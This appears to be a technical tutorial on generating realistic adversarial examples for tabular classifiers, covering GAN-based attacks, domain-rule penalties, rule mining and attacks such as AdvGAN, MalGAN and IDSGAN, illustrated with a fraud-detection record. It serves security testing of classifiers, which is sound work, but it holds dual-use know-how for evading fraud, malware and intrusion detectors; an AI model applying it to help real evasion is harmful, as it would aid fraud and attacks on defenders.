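# Generating realistic adversarial examples with constrained generative models

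## Adversarial examples, generative networks and records that cannot exist

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class. For example, it might label a card payment "fraudulent" or "legitimate". An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier's prediction changes but the input's true class does not. Security researchers make adversarial examples to find out how easily an attacker could fool a classifier. Generative networks, which are neural networks that produce new data, can make them in bulk. Once trained, a generative network alters a real record in one pass, whereas most other attacks search step by step for every record.

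Generative networks work well for producing adversarial images. When they generate tabular data, such as bank accounts, clinical records, or features of web addresses or network traffic, they often output records that cannot exist, such as an account whose average payment is larger than its largest payment. A constrained generative model is a generative network with the rules of the domain built in, so every record it outputs meets them.

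### Small changes and wrong predictions

The idea is older than deep learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, trace early cases to 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

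$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and $\|r\|_2$ is the length of the change. The last condition keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It is the only rule the altered image has to meet.

For every network and image tested, Szegedy et al. (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a change that people could hardly see but that made the network misclassify the image. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich". The direction of the change matters far more than its size. When random noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly, but tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing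 Adversarial Examples*, describe such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

Later work usually fixes the permitted size in advance. In the definition that Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give as the most common one, an altered input $x'$ with true label $y$ is adversarial if

$$\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\neq y.$$

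The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed between the original and the altered record. The subscript $p$ specifies how that distance is measured. With $p=2$, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, or L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two records in each column.

A small bank record will serve as the running example. It has three columns: the largest, the average and the smallest transaction on an account, in euros. The original record is (50, 45, 42), and the bank's classifier correctly labels the account fraudulent. If the fraudster alters the record to (57, 48, 42), the differences are 7, 3 and 0, and the L2 distance is $\sqrt{49+9+0}\approx 7.6$. A budget of 8 permits the change and a budget of 7 does not. (In real tables, researchers usually rescale the columns first, often to run from 0 to 1, since otherwise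 a column in euros would swamp a column in years.)

The perturbation budget is a proxy for whether the true class has stayed the same, which nobody can compute. The proxy is reasonable for photographs, because a panda with imperceptibly different pixels is still a panda, but this does not show how well it works for tables.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, as in fraud detection, where the attacker nearly always wants the label "legitimate".

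The attacker's knowledge makes more difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture, parameters and training data, and can compute exactly how its output responds to a small change in each column. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. The attacker may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box tests make very strong assumptions, but Vassilev and colleagues defend them as a way to measure a system against the worst case. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical.

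Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large share of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. An attacker without access to a bank's classifier can therefore train a substitute, use full knowledge of it to make adversarial examples, and try them on the real classifier.

### Generative adversarial networks

Despite the similar name, a generative adversarial network (GAN) has no built-in connection with adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it as a way to produce new data that resemble a given dataset. The word "adversarial" refers to two networks with opposed training objectives. The generator $G$ turns random numbers into a record. The discriminator $D$ takes a record and outputs the probability that it came from the real data.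 The 2014 paper compares them to counterfeiters and police, each improving because the other does. Training adjusts the discriminator to make the following value $V$ as large as possible, and the generator to make it as small as possible:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

Piece by piece:

- $x$ is a real record drawn from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and $D(x)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives it of being real.
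- $z$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a fixed noise distribution, $G(z)$ is the record that the generator makes from it, and $D(G(z))$ is the discriminator's probability for that record.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such draws, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Both terms are logarithms of probabilities, so $V$ cannot exceed 0. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for real records and 0.1 for generated ones, $V=\log 0.9+\log 0.9\approx-0.21$. As the generator improves to the point where the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every record, $V$ falls to $2\log 0.5=-\log 4\approx-1.39$.

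Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the minimum. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated records. Substituting this into $V$ gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, a measure of their difference that is zero only when they are identical. The best possible generator therefore reproduces the real distribution exactly. The proof assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. In practice, training alternates short updates of the two networks, and a generator that trains too long against an unchanged discriminator may map many different noise inputs to the same output.

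$V$ has no term for the rules of a domain. A generator that matched the real distribution exactly would never produce an account whose average exceeds its maximum, because no real account has this property, but a generator that only approximates the distribution might.

Work on tables uses several relatives of this design:

- WGAN replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score, which estimates how far the generated distribution lies from the real one. It was not designed for tables.
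- TableGAN adds a further network that predicts a record's label from its other columns, which discourages combinations that do not fit.
- CTGAN conditions the generator on a chosen category, so that rare categories get enough attention in training.
- TVAE is a variational autoencoder: one network compresses a record into a short code and another rebuilds the record from the code, with no discriminator. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) uses a model of this family for attacks, by altering the code and decoding the result.
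- Diffusion models, such as TabDDPM, start from noise and remove it in many small steps.

*Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian et al., 2024) turns WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN and TVAE into adversarial generators (AdvDGMs). An AdvDGM takes a real record as input instead of noise and outputs an altered version meant to fool a target classifier.

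### Why pixels are free and columns are not

A pixel can take any value in its range regardless of the pixels around it, so an image with a thousand slightly altered pixels is still an image. Columns in a table are more restricted. In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues sort these restrictions into three kinds. Some columns are immutable, such as a date of birth. Some have a fixed type or range, such as an age, which must be a whole number between 0 and 120, or an account type, which must come from a short list. Some columns depend on others, as when total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit-card debt.

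The bank record has rules of this last kind:

$$\text{largest}\ \ge\ \text{average}\ \ge\ \text{smallest}\ \ge\ 0.$$

These are domain rules, conditions that every real record in the domain meets. An example is valid if it meets every written rule. The altered record (57, 48, 42) is valid, but (48, 49, 42) is impossible because the average of a set of payments can't exceed the largest payment. The impossible record is 4.5 from the original, while the valid one is 7.6 away. A distance budget of 5 would therefore allow the impossible record and exclude the valid one, so a limit on distance can't replace the rules.

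Distance is also an inadequate test because a small change can alter the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the case of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". This is the smallest possible change if we count altered columns. But the applicant is now a worse risk, so a classifier that rejects the loan is right, and the altered record is not an adversarial example by the definition at the start.

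A database can accept a record that isn't credible. The blog post *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models* describes an attacker who changes the amount of a flagged card payment from 500 to 999,999,999, although the payer's income is 4,000. The classifier might let the changed payment pass, but an auditor would reject it.

Most of the mathematics still carries over from images. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) formulates a constrained attack as the usual search for the nearest misclassified input, with the added condition that the result must lie in $X_\Omega$, the set of inputs that satisfy the rules $\Omega$. For an image, $X_\Omega$ is the box $[0,1]^m$ of the 2013 formula. For a table, it can have an irregular shape. *Adversarial Robustness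 of Kernel Machines* (2026), for example, uses an attack that accounts for rules on the columns in its tabular tests, and scores classifiers only on the records that comply.

### The record and the account behind it

The classifier receives three numbers that the bank's software has computed from the account, not the account itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formulation of this distinction. The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the real objects, such as files, traffic and accounts. The feature space $\mathcal{X}$ contains the lists of numbers that classifiers take as input. A feature mapping $\varphi:\mathcal{Z}\to\mathcal{X}$ converts each object into its list of numbers.

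The hard part is getting from a record back to a set of payments. An account with payments of 50, 43 and 42 has the record (50, 45, 42), and so does an account with payments of 50, 45, 43 and 42. Other records, such as (48, 49, 42), belong to no account, because the average can't exceed the largest payment. An attack that changes the three numbers directly therefore doesn't determine which payments, if any, would produce its result. The fraudster also can't adjust one column at a time. On the three-payment account, a new payment of 57 raises the largest payment to 57 but also raises the average to 48. On the four-payment account, the same payment raises the average to 47.4. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products of a change to the real object "side-effect features".

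A realistic example corresponds to an object or history that an attacker could bring about. It must be valid, but validity alone does not make it realistic. Four alterations of the original record show this, assuming that the fraudster holds the three-payment account and can add payments but not erase old ones.

| Altered record | L2 distance from (50, 45, 42) | Valid? | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
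| (57, 48, 42) | 7.6 | yes | yes: one new payment of 57 |
| (48, 49, 42) | 4.5 | no | no: the average exceeds the largest |
| (50, 50, 42) | 5.0 | yes | no: no account has this record |
| (48, 45, 43) | 2.2 | yes | no: the old payments of 50 and 42 remain |

The record (50, 50, 42) passes all the written rules, but no account could have it. An average can equal the largest payment only if all payments are equal, and then the smallest would also be 50. The rules are therefore incomplete, and adding one would fix this. Dyrmishi and colleagues state in their 2022 paper that all records in $X_\Omega$ can occur in reality only if $\Omega$ captures all the constraints of the domain. Some other customer might well have the record (48, 45, 43), but this fraudster cannot reach it. No rule about single records would reveal that, because the obstacle is the change from the old record to the new one.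 The only realistic alteration of the four is also the farthest from the original.

Pierazzi and colleagues require more than reachability. The changes must be available to the attacker, and the altered object must still do what the attacker needs, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any processing before the classifier. Some of these four conditions are hard to automate, and plausibility may need a human judge.

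### Three open questions

1. **Why do generators break rules?** Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, trained five ordinary generators, with no attack involved, on six datasets with known rules. On a clinical dataset, four of the five broke at least one rule in more than 95% of their records, even though the rules include one as plain as maximum haemoglobin ≥ minimum haemoglobin. On a dataset of web addresses the rates ran from 3% to 11%. An explanation has to account for both results.

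2. **How can one enforce the rules?** One can punish violations during training, discard invalid records afterwards, or attach a repair layer, a differentiable final layer that moves a generated record into the set of valid records. Some earlier adversarial generators avoided the problem by changing only columns that no other column depends on. Dyrmishi and colleagues object, in their 2024 paper, that this leaves much of the space of possible attacks unsearched.

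3. **Do valid attacks measure the threat better?** The case in favour is simple: a tester who counts impossible records as successes reports attacks that nobody could carry out. But (50, 50, 42) and (48, 45, 43) would also count as successes if the classifier mislabelled them, so a high score on valid records can still overstate the danger. A low score may only mean that the generator searched badly.

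## Writing down the rules of the domain and checking them

### Kinds of rule

A tester needs a written list of rules to separate valid records from invalid ones. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes such lists for three datasets: Lending Club loans, web addresses (half of them phishing links), and network traffic (under 1% of it from a botnet).

The simplest rules fix the range and data type of a single column. For example, the number of slashes in a web address must be a non-negative whole number. Categories need a little more care because neural networks usually read them as a one-hot encoding, which has one column per category, with a 1 in exactly one of them and 0 in the rest. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a column that records whether a web page uses the "mailto" function. An attack that treats this column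 as an ordinary number may set it to 0.5, a value no page can have.

In the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 columns as immutable because the lender, not the applicant, controls them. In the botnet data, the attacker can change 432 of 756 columns.

Linear rules connect columns through sums and comparisons. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts, and a hostname can't be longer than the web address that contains it. The botnet data has 360 linear rules.

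A conditional rule applies only to some records. For example, if a web address contains "http", it must also contain a slash. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from network traffic, where only connections that use the TCP protocol can have TCP flags.

Product rules multiply or divide columns, as in total bytes = connections × bytes per connection. Seven of the ten relations in the loan data are non-linear. The adversarial generators that Dyrmishi and colleagues built in 2024 accept only linear inequalities. They can handle a linear equality if it is written as two opposite inequalities, but they can't handle a condition or a product.

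Simonetto and colleagues also let a rule refer to the original record. This matters for the fraudster from the first section, who can add payments but can't erase old ones. If the original record is (50, 45, 42), the largest payment can't fall below 50 and the smallest can't rise above 42, so (48, 45, 43) is excluded. Strictly speaking, these rules describe this attacker, not the domain. The botnet list has a similar rule that the attacker can't reduce the number of connections.

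### Where the rules come from

Documentation, such as a protocol standard or a data dictionary, gives general limits, like the maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes in the botnet list. But it often leaves out how the data were measured. In NSL-KDD, an old benchmark of network attacks, a rejected TCP connection always has zero bytes because, as Sheatsley and colleagues explain, the dataset counts bytes only after the opening handshake. Someone who read only the TCP standard would not find that rule.

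The code that computes the columns is the best source for relations between them. If one function computes the largest, average and smallest payment from the same list, the average must lie between the other two. But the code doesn't capture real-world limits on its inputs, and would compute an average even from payments that no bank allows. Outside testers may also lack access to the code, since companies often keep this processing secret.

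Experts know unwritten conventions, but they are slow and expensive, and they tend to miss rules that involve many columns or unusual cases. Most people asked for the rules of the bank record would write only largest ≥ average ≥ smallest ≥ 0, which allows the impossible record (50, 50, 42).

Mining the data can turn up rules that no expert thought of, but a pattern in the data may not be a rule of the domain. Even ranges have this problem. Simonetto and colleagues set the limits of each loan column at the minimum and maximum in the training data, so a loan slightly larger than any in that data counts as invalid.

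### From a rule to a penalty

An attack can use a yes-or-no check to reject a record, but not to work out how to fix it. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each rule into a penalty function that is zero when the record meets the rule and grows with the size of the violation. In the table, $a$ and $b$ stand for columns or expressions built from them, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the penalties of rules $A$ and $B$.

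| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b)$ |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b+\tau)$, with $\tau$ a very small number |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a$ is one of $c_1,\dots,c_k$ | the smallest of $\lvert a-c_1\rvert,\dots,\lvert a-c_k\rvert$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | $p_A+p_B$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | $\min(p_A,\ p_B)$ |

The bank record (48, 49, 42) is impossible because its average payment, 49 euros, exceeds its largest, 48. The rule average ≤ largest therefore gives a penalty of $\max(0, 49-48)=1$. The rules smallest ≤ average and 0 ≤ smallest give penalties of $\max(0, 42-49)=0$ and $\max(0, 0-42)=0$. The total is 1, and it falls to zero if the average drops by one euro or the largest payment rises by one. For (57, 48, 42), all three penalties are zero.

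The record (50, 50, 42) also gets a total of zero, so the list needs another rule. Either all payments are equal, or the average lies strictly between the smallest and the largest:

$$(\text{smallest}=\text{largest})\ \text{ or }\ (\text{smallest}<\text{average}\ \text{ and }\ \text{average}<\text{largest}).$$

With $\tau=0.01$, the left-hand alternative has a penalty of $\lvert 42-50\rvert=8$, and the right-hand one has a penalty of $\max(0,\,42-50+0.01)+\max(0,\,50-50+0.01)=0.01$. The record fails because the smaller penalty, 0.01, isn't zero. With this rule on the list, every record that passes belongs to some possible account, provided payments can take any value.

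The same table covers conditions and products. "If $A$ then $B$" means "not $A$, or $B$". For example, if a web address contains "http", it must also contain a slash. An address with one "http" and no slash misses both alternatives by 1, so its penalty is 1. A product rule can require a record's total bytes to equal its number of connections times its bytes per connection. A record with 10 connections, 500 bytes per connection and a total of 5,200 bytes then has a penalty of $\lvert 5200-10\times 500\rvert=200$.

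For strict inequalities, the penalty can be slightly positive even when the rule holds. An average of 49.995 is below a largest payment of 50, but with $\tau=0.01$ the penalty is 0.005. In whole-number columns, a tester can avoid this by writing $a+1\le b$ instead of $a<b$. The table has no row for "not equal", which the rule language allows, but a tester can write it as "$a<b$ or $b<a$".

A checker accepts a record only if all its penalties are zero, and an attack can follow the slope of the penalties towards valid records. The penalties' units affect only the attack, where 200 surplus bytes weigh 200 times as much as one missing slash. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses an attack built on the same translation.

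### Checking the list

Real records must satisfy the rules. If one fails, the rule is wrong, the record is corrupt, or the two use different rounding, and someone has to find out which. This check works best on records that were not used to write the rules.

Passing real records is weak evidence for a list of rules, since an empty list passes every record. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore also take a real record that passes, break a rule they know to be true, and check whether the list rejects the altered record. For the bank record, one could raise the average to 53 and leave the largest payment at 50. They use this test to grade mined rules, but it would also reveal a hand-written rule that has no effect because of a mistyped column name.

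The rules must also not contradict each other, and a single real record that meets all of them proves that they don't. Testing the rules one by one isn't enough, because a hundred rules that each reject a different 1% of the records would together reject every record. The figure to report is therefore the share of real records that pass every rule. If an original record already breaks a rule that involves only immutable columns, no allowed change can repair it, and the attack fails for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

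Rounding can make a correct rule reject a real account. Suppose an account has 1,999 payments of 50 euros and one of 42. Its exact average is 49.996, which the bank's software stores as 50.00. The stored record is then (50, 50, 42), which the new rule excludes. The tester can allow a small tolerance, though this lets some impossible records through, or add a column with the number of payments, so that the rule can check whether rounding explains the stored average.

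Tolerances also depend on the scale. If a column runs from 0 to 20,000 euros and the tester has rescaled it to 0–1, a tolerance of 0.001 allows an error of 20 euros. Dyrmishi and colleagues convert each record back to its original units before checking it.

Whole-number columns need rounding after the attack, and the rules have to be checked after the rounding. Simonetto and colleagues round towards the original value so that the result stays within its range, but this can still break a relation between columns. Suppose an attack raises a mortgage from 100 to 100.6, card debt from 50 to 50.6 and total debt from 150 to 151.2. The two debts add up to the total before rounding, but afterwards they are 100 and 50, and the total is 151.

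### How missing and wrong rules change the success rate

Suppose the classifier labels all four altered bank records from the first section "legitimate" and the perturbation budget is 8. The number of successes then depends only on the list of rules. Each row of the table adds one rule to those in the row above.

| Rules on the list | Alterations that count as successes |
|---|---|
| none | 4 |
| largest ≥ average ≥ smallest ≥ 0 | 3: (48, 49, 42) drops out |
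| all payments equal, or the average strictly between | 2: (50, 50, 42) drops out |
| old payments remain | 1: (48, 45, 43) drops out |
| largest ≤ 55 (a wrong rule) | 0: (57, 48, 42) drops out |

A missing rule inflates the score by letting in attacks that nobody could carry out, while a wrong rule excludes attacks that are feasible. Rule mining can produce a limit like the 55 euros here if no account in the training data has a larger payment, and this limit removes the only realistic attack. Excluding feasible attacks is arguably the worse error for a bank, because it gives false reassurance and the results don't reveal the mistake.

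In practice the rules also guide the attack's search for records, and a rule missing at that stage makes the attack look weaker rather than stronger. Simonetto and colleagues ran their attack with and without knowledge of the relations between columns, and applied all the rules in the final check both times. On the loan data, one neural network labelled 68.1% of the records correctly before the attack. This fell to 0.1% when the attack used the relations, but only to 54.2% when it didn't, mostly because the attack produced records that the check then rejected. On the web address data, the same type of network fell from 94.4% to 12.3% with the relations and to 22.4% without them, a much smaller gap. How much an incomplete list of rules matters therefore varies with the dataset.

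A tester who reports a low success rate should therefore state which rules the search used as well as which rules the check used.

### Learning rules from data

Sheatsley and colleagues tried to replace the expert with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with all candidate rules, deletes every rule that at least one real record breaks, and keeps the rest as the learned rules.

Their illustration uses two columns, protocol and service. Suppose the data contains SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. Two of the surviving rules are "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" and "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS". Together they correctly forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP. But the method can't distinguish impossible combinations from ones that are merely missing from the data. If the data contained no DNS over TCP, for example,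 the candidate rule "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH" would also survive and wrongly forbid that combination.

A list is sound if every record that passes is possible, and complete if every possible record passes. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that their method yields a sound list if it starts from all candidates, but only records already in the dataset pass such a list. So for their experiments they kept only the most permissive candidates, which name a single value per column, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. In the protocol example, however, the four records would delete every candidate of this form, and the algorithm would learn nothing.

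They applied the method to NSL-KDD and to a dataset of 10,000 phishing and legitimate web pages. Because the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of columns, they first cut NSL-KDD from 41 columns to 11 and the phishing data from 48 to 10. The cut to NSL-KDD reduced the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They also had to sort continuous columns into bins. They kept 5,330 of roughly 10,000 candidate rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 of about 8,400 for the phishing data.

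To see whether the rules held for new data, they relearned them from the training records alone and checked them against the test records. About 1.7% of the NSL-KDD test records and 0.45% of the phishing ones broke a rule. These rates are low, but the records are real, so each violation means that either a rule is wrong or the record is corrupt.

Some of the learned rules matched what network experts know, such as the one about rejected connections and zero bytes. Others only reflected the attacks in the dataset. One rule linked certain handshake errors to traffic spread across many destinations, a pattern that came almost exclusively from attackers probing the network. An attacker who behaved differently would violate that rule, but the traffic would still be valid.

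Sheatsley and colleagues then used the learned rules to check adversarial examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly changes a record's values in small steps to increase the classifier's error. Up to 82% of the examples broke the rules. Changing those examples back into valid records raised the classifier's accuracy by up to 34%, and the researchers concluded that domain rules make classifiers more robust.

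The 82% is good evidence that an attack designed for images produces many invalid records in tables. The evidence for the conclusion about robustness is weaker, because any example that the procedure couldn't repair counted as correctly classified. On the phishing data, this was about 40% of the PGD examples. They also designed an attack that changes one column at a time, and the procedure could repair nearly all of its examples. Ben-Tov and colleagues later tested the claim with a stronger attack of their own and rules learned by the same algorithm. They report that up to 87.6% of the attacks produced a misclassified record that met the rules, compared with at most 60.0% in the earlier work, which suggests that much of the apparent protection came from a weak search.

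Ben-Tov and colleagues mine a different kind of rule, which database researchers call a denial constraint. It lists comparisons between two records that can't all be true together. For instance, no two customers can have the same postcode but different cities. A rule is kept even if up to 1% of the training data violates it, so one corrupt record no longer causes a good rule to be discarded, as it would with Valiant's algorithm. On three datasets (phishing pages, bank marketing and personal income), they found that these rules gave a better balance between soundness and completeness. In a phishing test, attacks that satisfied the rules were also easier to turn into real web pages.

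To keep the mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues compare each column only with the same column in another record, arguing that most comparisons across columns make no sense. Their rules can therefore only approximate the bank record's constraint that average ≤ largest, using thresholds taken from other records. Their soundness test also relies on true rules written by hand, so it can't reveal a rule that nobody knows. Mining is most useful as a way to propose rules for a person to check against the code or the documentation.

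### Grouping columns by correlation

A tester could try to avoid rules altogether and change only those columns that seem unrelated to the rest. Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *NetDiffuser*, automate this choice for network traffic, as part of an attack that uses a diffusion model. They compute the correlation $r$ between every two columns, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the columns follow a straight line, and convert it to a distance:

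$$d=\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

A clustering algorithm then groups the columns that lie close together, and the attack alters only the columns outside these groups. On three datasets, it could alter 16 of 39, 30 of 77 and 27 of 78 columns.

The method needs no expert and works on any table of numbers. It also catches many obvious dependencies, such as those between the mean and the maximum of the same time intervals. But two features can be weakly correlated and still be bound by a rule. For example, four network flows might have smallest packets of 40, 40, 60 and 60 bytes and mean packet sizes of 100, 500, 100 and 500 bytes. The correlation between the two columns is zero, yet the minimum can never exceed the mean. An attack that raised the minimum of the first flow to 120 bytes and left the mean at 100 would produce an impossible record.

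Kumar and colleagues make a similar choice. They treat the minimum forward packet size as relatively independent of the mean packet size. They concede that changing one can influence the other, but consider the correlation weak enough to justify this. The mean in their example covers packets in both directions, so the forward minimum can exceed it when the replies are small. But the forward minimum still limits how low the mean can be. If a flow has two forward packets of at least 1,000 bytes and four backward packets of at least 40, its mean is at least $(2\times1000+4\times40)/6=360$ bytes. If the forward minimum rises to 1,200, the mean must be at least 427. This rule involves five columns (two minimums, two packet counts and the mean), so correlations between pairs of columns are a poor way to find it.

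Another weakness of the distance formula is that it gives the largest possible distance, $d=2$, to two columns that move in exactly opposite directions ($r=-1$), even though each determines the other. For example, the share of forward packets and the share of backward packets are this far apart because they always add up to 1.

A strong correlation between two columns doesn't prove that a rule links them either. Income and loan size may rise together in the data, but an applicant with a modest income can still request a large loan. Enforcing the correlation as a rule would make the generator miss realistic attacks, just as a wrong rule does.

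Kumar and colleagues judge whether their altered traffic is realistic by measuring how far its overall distribution is from that of real traffic and inspecting some records by hand. The distance can be small even when many records break a rule, because a minimum slightly above its mean hardly changes either column's distribution. Counting the records in which a minimum exceeds the corresponding mean would be a more direct test and takes one line of code.

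## Training a generator to attack, and why its records break the rules

A tester can use a written list of rules to recognise invalid records, but the rules have no effect on a generator unless someone builds them in. A generator learns only from its loss, a number that training minimises. Most adversarial generators use a loss that comes from work on images and has no term for domain rules.

### AdvGAN, MalGAN and IDSGAN

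Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced the image attack, which they named AdvGAN. Its generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a change $G(x)$, so that the altered image is $x+G(x)$. A discriminator then estimates whether this is a real image of the original class, and the target classifier labels it. The loss combines three terms:

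$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the classifier assigns the label the attacker wants. $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual GAN objective, with altered images in place of images made from noise. $L_{\text{hinge}}$ is the average of $\max(0,\|G(x)\|_2-c)$, which is zero when every change $G(x)$ has length at most $c$, a chosen bound. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale the last two terms.

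Once trained, AdvGAN altered 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds, while an attack that optimises each image separately took more than three hours. AdvGAN also no longer needed access to the classifier. For classifiers that an attacker can only query, Xiao and colleagues trained a stand-in network to imitate the outputs. A stand-in trained only on unaltered images may imitate the classifier badly on altered ones, so they alternated between updating the generator and updating the stand-in on the classifier's outputs for the newly altered images. Against one classifier of handwritten digits, this raised the attack's success rate from 30.7% to 93.4%.

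The discriminator made the attack both stronger and more lifelike. On handwritten digits, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change, AdvGAN succeeded on 98.3% of images with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. A follow-up, *AdvGAN++* (2019), starts from latent features, which are numbers a network computes from the image, because they are easier to disturb than the image.

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, which attacks malware detectors, a year before AdvGAN. Each record has 160 yes-or-no columns, one for each system function that a program might call. The generator can only add functions, because removing one might stop the program from working. The second network stands in for the detector, rather than comparing the results with real programs as a GAN's discriminator normally would. MalGAN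 reduced one detector's recognition rate from 95% to 0.2%.

IDSGAN, which Lin, Shi and Xue published in 2022, applies a similar design to detectors of network intrusions. Both are among the attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues criticise for leaving part of the space unsearched, because they hold functional features fixed. (The paper prints "non-functional", evidently a slip.)

Each column in the bank record depends on the others, so a generator restricted to independent columns couldn't change any of them, even though the fraudster can turn (50, 45, 42) into (57, 48, 42) with a single payment. Holding features fixed also doesn't guarantee realism. MalGAN outputs a list of function calls, but a working program with that list may not exist.

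### The loss for tabular generators

To turn WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN and TVAE into adversarial generators, Dyrmishi and colleagues keep each one's original loss and add two terms:

$$L_{\text{AdvDGM}} = L_{\text{DGM}} - \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + \beta L_{\text{pert}}$$

- $L_{\text{DGM}}$, the generative term, is the loss that the generator already had. For a standard GAN, it is the average of $\log(1-D(\tilde{x}))$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered record and $D(\tilde{x})$ is the discriminator's probability that it is real.
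- $L_{\text{adv}}$, the adversarial term, is the target classifier's error on $\tilde{x}$, measured against a label $y$. With cross-entropy, a common choice, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y$.
- $L_{\text{pert}}=\|\tilde{x}-x\|$, the perturbation term, is the distance between the original and the altered record.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, for which Dyrmishi and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100. In AdvGAN, $\alpha$ belongs to the generative term, so the two papers' values aren't comparable.

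The generator takes the real record $x$ as input, but the paper's formula for $L_{\text{DGM}}$ still contains the noise symbol $z$, apparently left over from the ordinary GAN. The formula needs $x$ in place of $z$ to match the design described in the text. Without noise, a GAN-based generator produces only one altered version of each original record, so a tester gets one attempt per record. MalGAN adds noise to its input to get several different attempts.

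The minus sign before $L_{\text{adv}}$ is correct only if $y$ is the true label. Training reduces the total loss, so it increases $L_{\text{adv}}$ and pushes the classifier's prediction away from $y$. Dyrmishi and colleagues call $y$ the "target class label", which could also mean the label the attacker wants, but then training would push the prediction away from that label. Xiao and colleagues use the attacker's preferred label, so their formula has a plus sign.

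The printed definition of $L_{\text{adv}}$ also takes a maximum over all changes within the perturbation budget. In practice, the generator outputs one change per record, and training gradually improves these changes. The loss penalizes every unit of distance, whereas AdvGAN's hinge term penalizes only distance beyond $c$. This penalty doesn't enforce the budget, so a generated record can exceed it, and the tester has to check for this afterwards.

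The loss can favour an impossible record over a realistic one. Suppose the three bank columns are divided by 100, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=10$. Suppose also that the discriminator gives both altered records below a 0.4 probability of being real, and the classifier gives both a 0.2 probability of being fraudulent.

| Term | (48, 49, 42), impossible | (57, 48, 42), realistic |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{DGM}}=\log(1-0.4)$ | −0.51 | −0.51 |
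| $-\alpha L_{\text{adv}}=\log 0.2$ | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| $\beta L_{\text{pert}}$ | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Total | −1.67 | −1.36 |

The impossible record has the lower loss because it is closer to the original. The discriminator would reverse that order only if it gave the impossible record a probability below about 0.18.

### One training step

A single update of a GAN-based generator runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of real records and rescales each column. The record (50, 45, 42) becomes (0.50, 0.45, 0.42).
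2. The generator outputs an altered version, say (0.48, 0.49, 0.42).
3. The program converts this back to euros, which gives (48, 49, 42). The rules apply to these original units, so this is where a repair layer would act. Without one, the record goes through unchanged.
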